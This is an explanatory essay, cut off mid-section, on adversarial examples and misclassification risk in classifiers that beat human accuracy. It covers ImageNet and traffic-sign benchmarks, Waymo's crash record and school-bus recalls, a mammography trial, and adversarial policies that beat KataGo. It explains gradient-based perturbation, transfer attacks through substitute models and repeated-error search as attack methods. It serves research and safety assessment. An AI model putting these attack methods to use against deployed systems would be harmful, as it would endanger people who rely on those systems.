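# Adversarial vulnerability and misclassification risk in systems more accurate than people

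## Human-level accuracy and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as types of road sign, breeds of dog or the people on a staff register. Most classifiers today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a training procedure sets using labelled examples. On some standard tests, these programs have made fewer mistakes than the people who took the same tests. However, someone can often fool a classifier by altering a picture so slightly that a person sees no change. An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed or chosen to make a model err.

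A hospital or carmaker that replaces a human judge with a more accurate program gains accuracy in ordinary use but takes on a risk from adversarial examples that the human may not have carried. Whether the gain outweighs the risk depends partly on how large the gain is, and the evidence that programs are better than humans comes from rather peculiar tests of few people. It is safest to use "superhuman" to mean only that a program is more accurate than a specified group of people on a specified test.

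### Who the humans were

An early claim of human-level accuracy came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a competition that researchers in Bochum ran in 2011 on 51,840 small images in 43 classes, cut from about ten hours of daytime driving video. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) reported in *Man vs. Computer* that the winning entry, a committee of neural networks, classified 99.46% of the test images correctly. They also split the 12,630 test images into random batches of about 400 and showed them, each image once, to 32 people, who averaged 98.84%.

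Some of those people may have drawn harder batches, so the organisers tested eight candidates on the same 500 images and had the best one label the entire test set over several sessions. This person scored 99.22%, making about 99 errors. The winning team's paper, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), put the human error count at twice the network's 68, which is true of the average participant. The network made only about 30 fewer errors than the selected person, though the difference is still statistically significant (p = 0.014). That person beat every other algorithm in the final.

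The network and the best individual made different kinds of mistakes. More than 70% of the individual's errors were on speed-limit signs, typically at a resolution too low to tell one digit from another, and this person made no errors on images larger than 45 pixels. The network's lead must therefore come entirely from images of 45 pixels or smaller, whereas a driver approaching a sign gets a larger view. Over 15% of the network's errors came from one physical sign, a diamond-shaped right-of-way sign whose yellow centre had washed out in overexposed frames, though people find that shape unmistakable. Stallkamp and colleagues warned that their set-up was unfamiliar to the participants and unlike real traffic. The best entry on the public leaderboard, GTSRB's *Results*, has since reached 99.71%, and the human figure beside it is still the 98.84% average.

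The better-known claim concerns ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that became the field's standard test. Its organisers scored entries by top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among the program's five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports human error for two annotators. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. On the first annotator's images, GoogLeNet, the best program of 2014, had an error of 6.8%, so a practised person was still more accurate.

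*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% and claimed the first result to beat the human error rate of 5.1%. The 4.94% came from combining several networks, and the best single network had an error of 5.71%. The human figure came from testing one person on 1,500 images. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, several times the claimed lead of 0.16 points.

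Much of the human error had little to do with eyesight. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 24% of the first annotator's mistakes to not realising that the right category was on the list, and 37% to fine distinctions between species, in a test that included more than 120 breeds of dog. Missing a small or thin object caused about a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors but none of the annotator's. The two annotators also made different mistakes. On the 204 images that both had labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet's error rate was 4.9%.

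In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) revised how human and machine accuracy are compared. They argued that top-5 scoring, which allows five guesses, is too lax because ImageNet contains five kinds of turtle, and a program that detects a turtle can name all five. Allowing only one guess is too strict because many photographs show objects from several ImageNet categories. One picture officially labeled "picket fence" has a bride's gown and a groom in the foreground. Three of the researchers reviewed 182,597 distinct predictions by 72 models on some 40,000 images and marked each as right or wrong. About 18% of the original test images had more than one correct label. The resulting measure, multi-label accuracy, counts a single guess as right if it matches any of an image's correct labels.

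Five of the paper's co-authors then took the test. They trained for two months, wrote a labelling guide, and could consult 100 example pictures per category. On the original images they scored between 91.9% and 97.3%; the best model of 2020 scored 95.5%. All five beat the models of early 2015, by 3 to 9 points, so the first claim of superhuman accuracy would not have held on this test. Shankar and colleagues also used ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected using the original method. The people's scores changed by less than one point, while the models' scores fell by 5 to 8 points. The best model scored 89.6%, below all five people.

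These labellers were not typical, and three of them had seen the test images more than six months earlier. The two who had not seen them also beat the best model on both sets. Human accuracy evidently depends a great deal on preparation, so the same program can be more accurate than one group of people and less accurate than another. An annotator with 100 practice images makes more than twice as many errors as one with 500, and both have had more practice than most people.

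*When does dough become a bagel?*, a later review of the remaining ImageNet errors, found that the best models had since exceeded 97% on the multi-label test, about the level of the best labeller in 2020. Nearly half of their supposed mistakes were not mistakes, but 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers. Models also fell short of people on damaged pictures. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed 7,718 people images with blur, noise, frost and other corruptions for a fifth of a second each. No model matched the people across the whole range from intact to unrecognisable.

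The most recent comparison, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), measures agreement with people instead of accuracy. It used four strong ImageNet classifiers, trained to resist adversarial attacks, to generate 1,008 images on which two of the four confidently gave different answers. Sixty people then chose between the two answers. Each classifier matched an individual's choice about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), whereas the majority view of the other participants matched it in 85.0% to 86.8% of cases. The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because when two models give opposite answers to a two-way question, a person must agree with exactly one of them, so the average across the models has to be near 50%. The experiment could still have found that one model matched people's choices more often than the rest,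 but it did not. Better evidence comes from 17 other classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The images were selected to be divisive, so these figures do not estimate how often people and models disagree on ordinary photographs.

### The discovery of 2013

Two groups found at about the same time that a deliberate search could produce errors in neural networks. Battista Biggio and colleagues published first, in 2013, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues followed late that year. Goodfellow (2018) gives an insider's account in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, since he co-wrote the second paper and coined the term "adversarial example" for it. Szegedy's group started from a photograph that the network classified correctly. They computed the gradient, which gives the direction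 to change each pixel to raise the network's confidence in another class, and adjusted the pixels slightly in those directions. The result looked the same to a person, but the network consistently misclassified it.

Goodfellow lists work from the mid-2000s on securing simpler learned systems against attack. He says interest surged late because, until about 2013, "mistakes were the rule, not the exception". The winning error rate on ImageNet was 28.2% in 2010 and still 16.4% in 2012. When a program misclassifies one photograph in six, one more error reveals little. By 2014 the rate was 6.7%, and an error that anybody could produce on demand had become strange. This explanation is a participant's recollection that nobody has tested as history, but the dates are consistent with it.

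He ties the point to an assumption behind nearly all accuracy figures, that test pictures come independently from the same source as the training pictures. Under that assumption, a score of 99.46% predicts future performance. An attacker can break the assumption by submitting inputs that the source would rarely or never produce, or by finding one input that the system misclassifies and submitting it repeatedly. For the second method, any one of the 68 errors in the traffic-sign test would be enough.

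### The terms

Goodfellow prefers to define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The attacker may alter an existing input by any amount, or not at all. For example, Goodfellow went out of his way to find an apple in a mesh bag and photographed it with his phone, and a leading vision model tagged the photo only as "material". Mistakes are judged against the correct answer. Human judgement is the best available approximation to that answer, though people misperceive things too. An adversarial example may also fail to fool the model. If success were part of the definition, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%, and there would be nothing to measure.

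In most laboratory tests, the attacker takes an ordinary test image and may change each pixel value by no more than a fixed amount, called the perturbation budget, such as 4/255 or 8/255 of the brightness range. The testers choose a budget small enough that the picture should still show the same thing, so they can reuse the original label instead of asking a person to check every attacked image. Goodfellow calls this setup a toy game that is useful for basic research but does not model real security problems.

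Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound, because a stronger attack may lower it. To make results comparable, researchers commonly use AutoAttack, a suite of automated attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, and RobustBench, a public collection of models ranked by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The choice of attack affects the measured accuracy. One of the four networks that Reznik and colleagues used had a clean accuracy of 71.0%; at a budget of 4/255, its accuracy on the same thousand images was 46.5% under a standard hundred-step gradient attack and 42.2% under AutoAttack. Whatever resistance such networks have comes from adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the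 model during training and trains it to classify the attacked images correctly.

A threat model sets out what the attacker wants, what he knows, what he can change and what resources he has. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition camera into a secure building has to be mistaken for a particular person with access, which is harder than causing just any error. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack he has no such access, though Goodfellow complains that authors use this term loosely, with some letting the attacker send trial inputs and see the answers and others allowing no contact at all.

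Denying attackers access to a model gives limited protection, because adversarial examples transfer between models, meaning that an input built to fool one tends to fool others. An attacker can train a substitute model, build an input that fools it, and send that input to the real target. Building the input to fool several substitutes at once makes success more likely. In a 2016 experiment that Goodfellow reproduces, images were built to fool four networks, and a fifth network that was not used to make them classified only between 0% and 6% of them correctly.

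### How tiny changes add up

A simple calculation shows why an invisible change can have a large effect. Take a classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A positive score means "dog" and a negative one means "not a dog". A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, so n = 150,528. Suppose each brightness value runs from 0 to 1, the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, and the attacker changes each brightness value by 1/255, one step on the brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

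An attacker who knows the weights lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. All 150,528 changes then push the score the same way, and the total shift is

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Now suppose that somebody tosses a coin for each value to decide whether it goes up or down. Most of the pushes cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

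√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

(If the sizes of the weights follow a bell curve, it is about 0.019.) Both altered pictures differ from the original by the same amount at every point, and all three look alike to a person. Yet the chosen change moves the score almost 400 times as far as the random one. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, a shift of 5.9 can lower its confidence that the picture shows a dog from 95% to 5%.

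Random noise is therefore a poor test of resistance to attack, since a model can withstand any amount of random noise at this scale and still fail when the changes follow a particular direction. The size of the chosen shift also depends on the number of inputs. For a 48 by 48 image, the size that the winning traffic-sign network used, the same weights give a shift of only 0.27. The attacker needs only the signs of the weights, which helps to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Goodfellow shows two simple classifiers that learned similar weights from different sets of handwritten 3s and 7s, so an image that fools one will tend to fool the other.

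Shrinking the weights would shrink the effect. Goodfellow reports that this eventually makes a model robust but leaves it relatively inaccurate on clean data. In a real network, unlike a simple sum, the response to one pixel depends on all the others. A gradient attack therefore treats the network as a weighted sum only close to the picture, takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and steps again, while keeping every pixel within the budget.

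Researchers and regulators can judge adversarial vulnerability by average harm compared with people, by the worst errors an attacker can find, by what real attackers do, or by human perception. The choice between average harm and the worst case depends on whether a rare error counts for more once somebody can produce it at will. The choice between average harm and real attacks depends on whether past rates of attack will hold when a system becomes worth attacking. The choice between the worst case and real attacks depends on whether an attack matters before anyone has the motive and means to carry it out. Choosing between human perception and average harm requires deciding whether a mistake no person would make is worse than an equally harmful one that a person would make. Choosing between human perception and the worst case requires deciding whether an input that also fools people counts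 against the machine, and choosing between human perception and real attacks requires deciding whether it matters that nobody can see the alteration.

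## Judging by average harm compared with people

On the average-harm view, a hospital or transport authority should estimate how much harm a system does per patient or per mile, estimate the same for the people it would replace, and choose whichever does less. Writers on automated driving say a system has a "positive risk balance" when it does less harm than human drivers. The total includes harm from deliberate attacks, so a death caused by a doctored road sign counts the same as one caused by a drunk driver. If the system's total is lower, an authority that keeps human drivers because it fears doctored signs accepts more deaths overall.

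### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They used a model of future road deaths to compare releasing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not save lives in the long term under any of the conditions they explored. The death toll from waiting ranged from comparable to that of early release to more than half a million higher. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, early release could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

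In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Mark Rosekind, then head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, puts American road deaths in 2015 at 35,200. By a rough calculation from that figure, if cars 10% safer than human drivers drove half of all miles, about 1,760 fewer people would die each year. Cars 90% safer would save about 15,840, but selling the less safe cars first need not stop anyone from building these.

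The argument weakens if early release does delay the better cars. In this example, each year's delay in moving from cars 10% safer than human drivers to cars 90% safer would result in 14,080 more deaths, as many as the early cars prevent in eight years. A widely reported attack on cars that were only slightly safer than people might cause such a delay by prompting a ban or discouraging buyers.

### Waymo's crash record

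The largest body of evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. By the end of June 2026 its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. (The counts in the first three rows follow from its percentages.)

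| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's own researchers did this analysis. They took the company's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of every operator of automated vehicles, and counted them regardless of fault. For the human rates, they used police records and mileage estimates from the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Because drivers don't report many crashes to the police, the researchers raised the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. They did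 not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are on those two measures.

Outsiders can check much of Waymo's assessment of its own safety, which matters because a company has an interest in judging itself favorably. The crash data are public, and the method passed peer review in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among human drivers generally. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the gap.

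The 95% figure is the least certain because it rests on about three crashes. Waymo includes a crash in that row only when a police report confirms the injury's severity, and it marks cases without a report as unknown. Even ten such crashes would be 83% below the human figure.

The comparison group matters as much here as it did for ImageNet. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. There is also no public benchmark for taxi drivers, the people a robotaxi most directly replaces. The benchmark also varies by place. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo has 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo's larger percentage reduction in San Francisco (90%, against 71% in Phoenix) therefore comes entirely from the higher human rate there. Waymo's results support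 the claim that its cars are safer than the average driver on the city streets where they operate, but don't establish how the cars would do on snow, which is rare in those cities.

### Breast screening with radiologists still reading

MASAI, a Swedish medical trial, provides a better-controlled comparison. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without a program that analyses mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other group, according to Lund University, the program gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports how many cancers each method missed.

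The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers with the program and 93 without it.

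ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction, which is too strong. The difference between two groups of this size would have a standard deviation of about 13 cancers from chance alone, so a gap of 11 is unremarkable. Gommers and her colleagues had set out to test whether the new arrangement was no worse by more than an agreed margin, and it passed. There was firmer evidence of improvement in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches. epocrates reports that it was significantly higher than the control group's 73.8% (p = 0.031), while both groups had the same specificity, with 98.5% of healthy women correctly cleared.

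On the average-harm view this is a good result, because the program also reduced the reading workload and breast radiologists are scarce. Gommers suggested in AJMC that patients might wait less as a result. But both groups in the trial had radiologists, so it cannot show that a hospital could safely remove the last human reader. That reader also matters if someone tampers with a mammogram to give it a falsely low score, because one radiologist would still look at it, though a second would not.

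### What miles without attackers can measure

Deaths are so rare that a fleet needs an enormous mileage to show that it causes fewer of them. Suppose that people die at a rate of r per mile, independently of one another, and that a fleet drives m miles. The chance of seeing no deaths is e^(−rm). To show with 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is no worse than r, m must be large enough that a fleet with exactly that rate would get through without a death only 5% of the time:

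e^(−rm) = 0.05, so m ≈ 3.00/r

At the American rate that RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, m is about 275 million miles. In *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Smith (2018) quotes this figure from an earlier RAND report. According to the same passage, 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

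Waymo's mileage is now just short of 275 million miles, but that total is enough only if nobody has died. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage still too small for a statistically significant result.

The no-deaths test would also fail to identify the cars that Kalra and Groves want to release. A fleet 10% safer than human drivers would average 2.7 deaths per 275 million miles, and would have only a 7% chance of driving that far without one. It would have to drive more than 20 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating a 10% improvement in the death rate. Waymo's fleet had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026 (Quartz, 2026), so it added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, 20 billion miles would take about a century. In practice, a regulator would have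 to infer the death rate from injuries and airbag deployments, which happen often enough to measure.

Waymo researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had to react. The simulations included only crashes that human drivers had, so they leave out any that only a machine would have.

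Driving more miles does not show how often attacks will cause crashes. If no attack had caused a crash in 271.3 million miles, the same formula would suggest, with 95% confidence, fewer than one such crash per 90 million miles. That conclusion assumes that future cases will be like past ones, as Goodfellow found accuracy figures do. The assumption is reasonable for rain or drunk pedestrians, whose frequency does not depend on what anyone has learned about the car's software. But an attacker may begin only after someone publishes a method that works or after the cars become worth attacking. A mileage record made while nobody was attacking the cars therefore measures ordinary risk, and risk under attack has to be estimated from other evidence.

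### Koopman's objection and the school buses

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer known for his work on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a positive risk balance, meaning less harm on average than human drivers cause, is not enough to make a car acceptably safe. The average can improve while the machine introduces new kinds of failure or shifts harm from one group of people to another. For example, if human drivers injured 90 car occupants and 10 pedestrians over some distance, and automated cars injured 40 occupants and 20 pedestrians over the same distance, total injuries would fall by 40%, but injuries to pedestrians, who did not choose to ride in the cars, would double. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, Koopman also called a RAND paper on mileage calculations dated and gave several reasons why such a calculation may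 not show that the cars are acceptably safe.

Waymo's figures show no such shift onto pedestrians or cyclists as a whole. But some groups are too small to have a row in the table, such as children getting on and off school buses. Waymo's cars began to endanger these children in September 2025. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses illegally, including one in which a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

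The system that made these misjudgements has a better crash record than people. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the filing for its recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles, Waymo attributed them to a software change rather than a failure to recognise the buses. The cars were stopping, or had stopped, and then set off again too early. Waymo had programmed them to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on.

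The stated defect was thus in prediction and priorities. Waymo did cite poor visibility in one case, the Atlanta incident that prompted the federal investigation. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, the company says the car approached from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible. Even then, Waymo did not claim that the software had mistaken a visible signal for something else.

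Waymo has named perception as a possible cause elsewhere. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it says its cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones because of wrong priorities, a failure to recognise the zone, or both. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), by contrast, the cars detected water that might be too deep to cross but sometimes slowed without stopping. A car can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly, so the accuracy of its image classifier is a poor guide to the safety of the whole vehicle.

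Waymo finished installing its correction on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. It messaged a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A person therefore made the misclassification that let the Waymo car proceed, but Waymo had designed the procedure so that one wrong answer was enough.

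Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began examining whether the recall was adequate on 9 November 2026, because most of the incidents had happened after the correction. The agency has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

Koopman's objection partly holds under this test. The software introduced a failure that had not appeared before August 2025, and the risk fell mainly on children. No collision followed the violations, so anyone tracking only crash counts would have had no warning. An unusually bad release would also be slow to show up in those counts, because Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions to get enough crashes to analyse. However, the case provides no evidence that the cars caused more injuries to schoolchildren than human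 drivers do.

### The defenders' answer

A defender of average harm can accept that crash counts miss dangerous behaviour and still ask how the cars compare with people. The natural measure is the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses before it decided on the recall. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, says he believes the November update made the cars better than human drivers at this, but the statement KSAT printed gives no rates. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. People break this rule too, as the five other vehicles that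 passed the bus in January show, but we can't estimate a rate from one scene.

The defender can also point to the harm that taking the cars off the road would cause. KSAT reports that the Austin school district wanted Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, over eight hours a day. Some passengers would then have travelled with human drivers. On Waymo's figures for Austin, people have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles and its own cars have 0.52, so every million miles that moved to average drivers would add about 2.7 injury crashes. The reduction in risk to schoolchildren is unknown and might be smaller. Koopman's point about groups still applies, because the people who would gain from keeping the cars running are mostly not the children at the bus stop. A regulator could address it by requiring lower average harm and also limiting the risk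 to any one group, which would keep the average-harm standard but make it stricter.

The defenders' best argument is that a company can correct a whole fleet at once. Waymo dates the first known event of this kind to 22 September 2025, and eight weeks later it had changed the software in all 3,067 affected cars, although the violations continued. Nobody could retrain that many human drivers in that time. But because the cars run the same software, one release introduced the fault across the fleet, and an attacker could reuse a successful method on many cars. Corrections also work better against accidents than against attacks, because an attacker whose method stops working can look for another.

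## Judging by the errors an attacker can find

On the worst-case view, an assessor should ask which errors a determined attacker could cause, and how much money and effort that would take, before asking how often a system errs in ordinary use. People who hold this view can accept that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. But they argue that a crash record, like a test score, is an average over situations nobody chose, so it doesn't show how the system would perform in situations chosen by an attacker.

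### Searching for one mistake

Most research on adversarial examples concerns attackers who alter pictures, so the inputs no longer come from the same source as the test pictures. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argued that researchers should also study attackers who draw inputs from the same source but break the assumption that they are independent. His simplest attack requires no knowledge of the model. The attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong, then submits that picture repeatedly. A typical classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so it will be wrong every time.

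The search is short, and the calculation is like the one for miles without a death. If a classifier has an error rate of r on ordinary pictures, then for a 95% chance of at least one error the attacker needs n random pictures, where

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

To have a 95% chance of finding an error, an attacker trying random pictures needs about 300 if the classifier's error rate is 1%. At 0.1% he needs about 3,000, which takes five minutes at ten tries a second. The network that won the traffic-sign competition had an error rate of 0.54%, so he would need about 555 signs, compared with about 257 against the average human participant, whose error rate was 1.16%. The network's greater accuracy adds only about 300 tries, which makes little difference to an attacker who can try signs freely.

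Goodfellow worked through a similar case with CIFAR-10, a standard test of 10,000 small pictures. A classifier with a 2% error rate makes its first mistake after 50 pictures on average. If the attacker spends the other 9,950 tries repeating that picture, the error rate rises to about 99.5%. To keep the error rate under this attack down to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of roughly 1 in 10,000. Goodfellow thought this was out of reach for many tasks because some inputs are ambiguous. Even that rate would not protect the classifier from an attacker with more than 10,000 tries.

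Adversarial training doesn't solve this problem, because it generally leaves the ordinary error rate unchanged or raises it. Making the classifier answer partly at random helps a little. But if there is any input on which the right answer is not the most likely one, an attacker who finds it will succeed at least half the time. Goodfellow suggested research into models that keep changing after release, so that an attacker may not be able to reuse a mistake, but he had no working defence to recommend.

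The calculation assumes that the attacker can try as often as he likes, see the results and use any error he finds. Someone who wants to get past a guarded face-recognition camera by wearing patterned glasses can't keep trying, because a failed attempt may get him arrested. But if he can buy a copy of the system, he can test it at home as often as he needs to. Goodfellow contrasted the camera with a program that detects faked photographs. A propagandist could upload hundreds of fakes from anonymous accounts, and almost any damaging picture would suit his purpose. The one that got through would also be more credible than if there were no detector.

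An attacker who needs a particular error has to search longer. If the system has a 1% error rate and only one error in a hundred would serve his purpose, he needs about 30,000 random tries for a 95% chance of finding a useful one. He would probably do better to build an input with gradients or a substitute model.

### One discovery, many failures

Security engineers call a flaw that defeats every system of a given kind at once a class break. Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, explains the idea with door locks in *Class Breaks* (2016). A burglar who picks a mechanical lock needs skill and time, and has to start again at the next door. Someone who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can make a card that opens every room, and can publish the method for unskilled people to use. Schneier compares the first case to burglaries, which happen to a few houses in a town each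 year, and the second to a flood, which hits all of them or none.

The same contrast applies to classifiers and people. Suppose a firm shows one randomly chosen picture to 1,000 copies of a classifier with a 1% error rate, and to 1,000 people who each independently have a 1% chance of getting it wrong. Both groups average ten wrong answers. The people will nearly always give between 1 and 20, while the copies will give none in 99% of cases and 1,000 in the rest. On the average-harm view, the two groups are equal, but an attacker who has found a picture the classifier gets wrong can get 1,000 wrong answers from the copies whenever he wants.

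The example makes people look more reliable than they are, since they often misread the same things. The two ImageNet annotators had error rates of 5.1% and 12.0%. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 0.6% of images, but they were both wrong on 2.4% of the images they had in common. That is only about five images, but it suggests that human errors overlap much more than chance would predict, though still much less than the errors of identical programs, which overlap completely.

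Schneier notes that class breaks are harder to insure against than floods because attackers, unlike floods, look for the flaw that will do the most damage and exploit it until somebody fixes it. In a world with class breaks, he writes, driverless cars are "much safer than people-driven cars, until suddenly they're not". He advises assuming that class breaks will happen and designing systems that stay secure when they do.

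An attacker can repeat exactly the same input most easily when submitting a file. A physical attack, such as an altered road sign, has to work across many slightly different pictures, because no two cars photograph the sign from quite the same place. An operator could also run several different models, but adversarial examples often transfer between models, which limits the benefit.

### Go programs that lose to amateurs' opponents

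The clearest evidence that a system can be highly skilled on average and still have a repeatable failure that is easy to trigger comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo plays better than any person once it uses more than 128 visits. At 512 visits, its rating is more than 600 points above the top-ranked human's, which implies it would win about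 97% of their games.

The researchers trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo using only legal moves. During training, the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, which puts the attack between white-box and black-box. The first version exploited a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

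They then repeated the training against the corrected KataGo and got a different strategy, now called the cyclic attack. The attacking program builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

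The attacking program plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The attack also transferred, though weakly, to two programs it had not been trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, with both programs at settings where the best human players almost never beat them.

A person can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and expert Go player, studied the games and learned to play without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on a public Go server. He also beat it when it started with nine free stones, an advantage that would let a professional beat any opponent. KataGo had been widely used since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. As with Waymo's mileage, years of use without attacks gave little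 evidence of how well the program would withstand one.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about these games, draws the conclusion in its title. KataGo is superhuman in ordinary play against professionals, but not if the test is whether any person can beat it reliably. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which beats people or strong programs, from perfect play, which chooses a best move in every legal position. It uses Connect Four and Chomp, small games in which an exact solver can check each move. No such solver exists for full-size Go, so researchers have to look for KataGo's mistakes by attacking it.

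### Three attempts to close the gap

An attack that an amateur can understand seems easy to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained new attackers against each.

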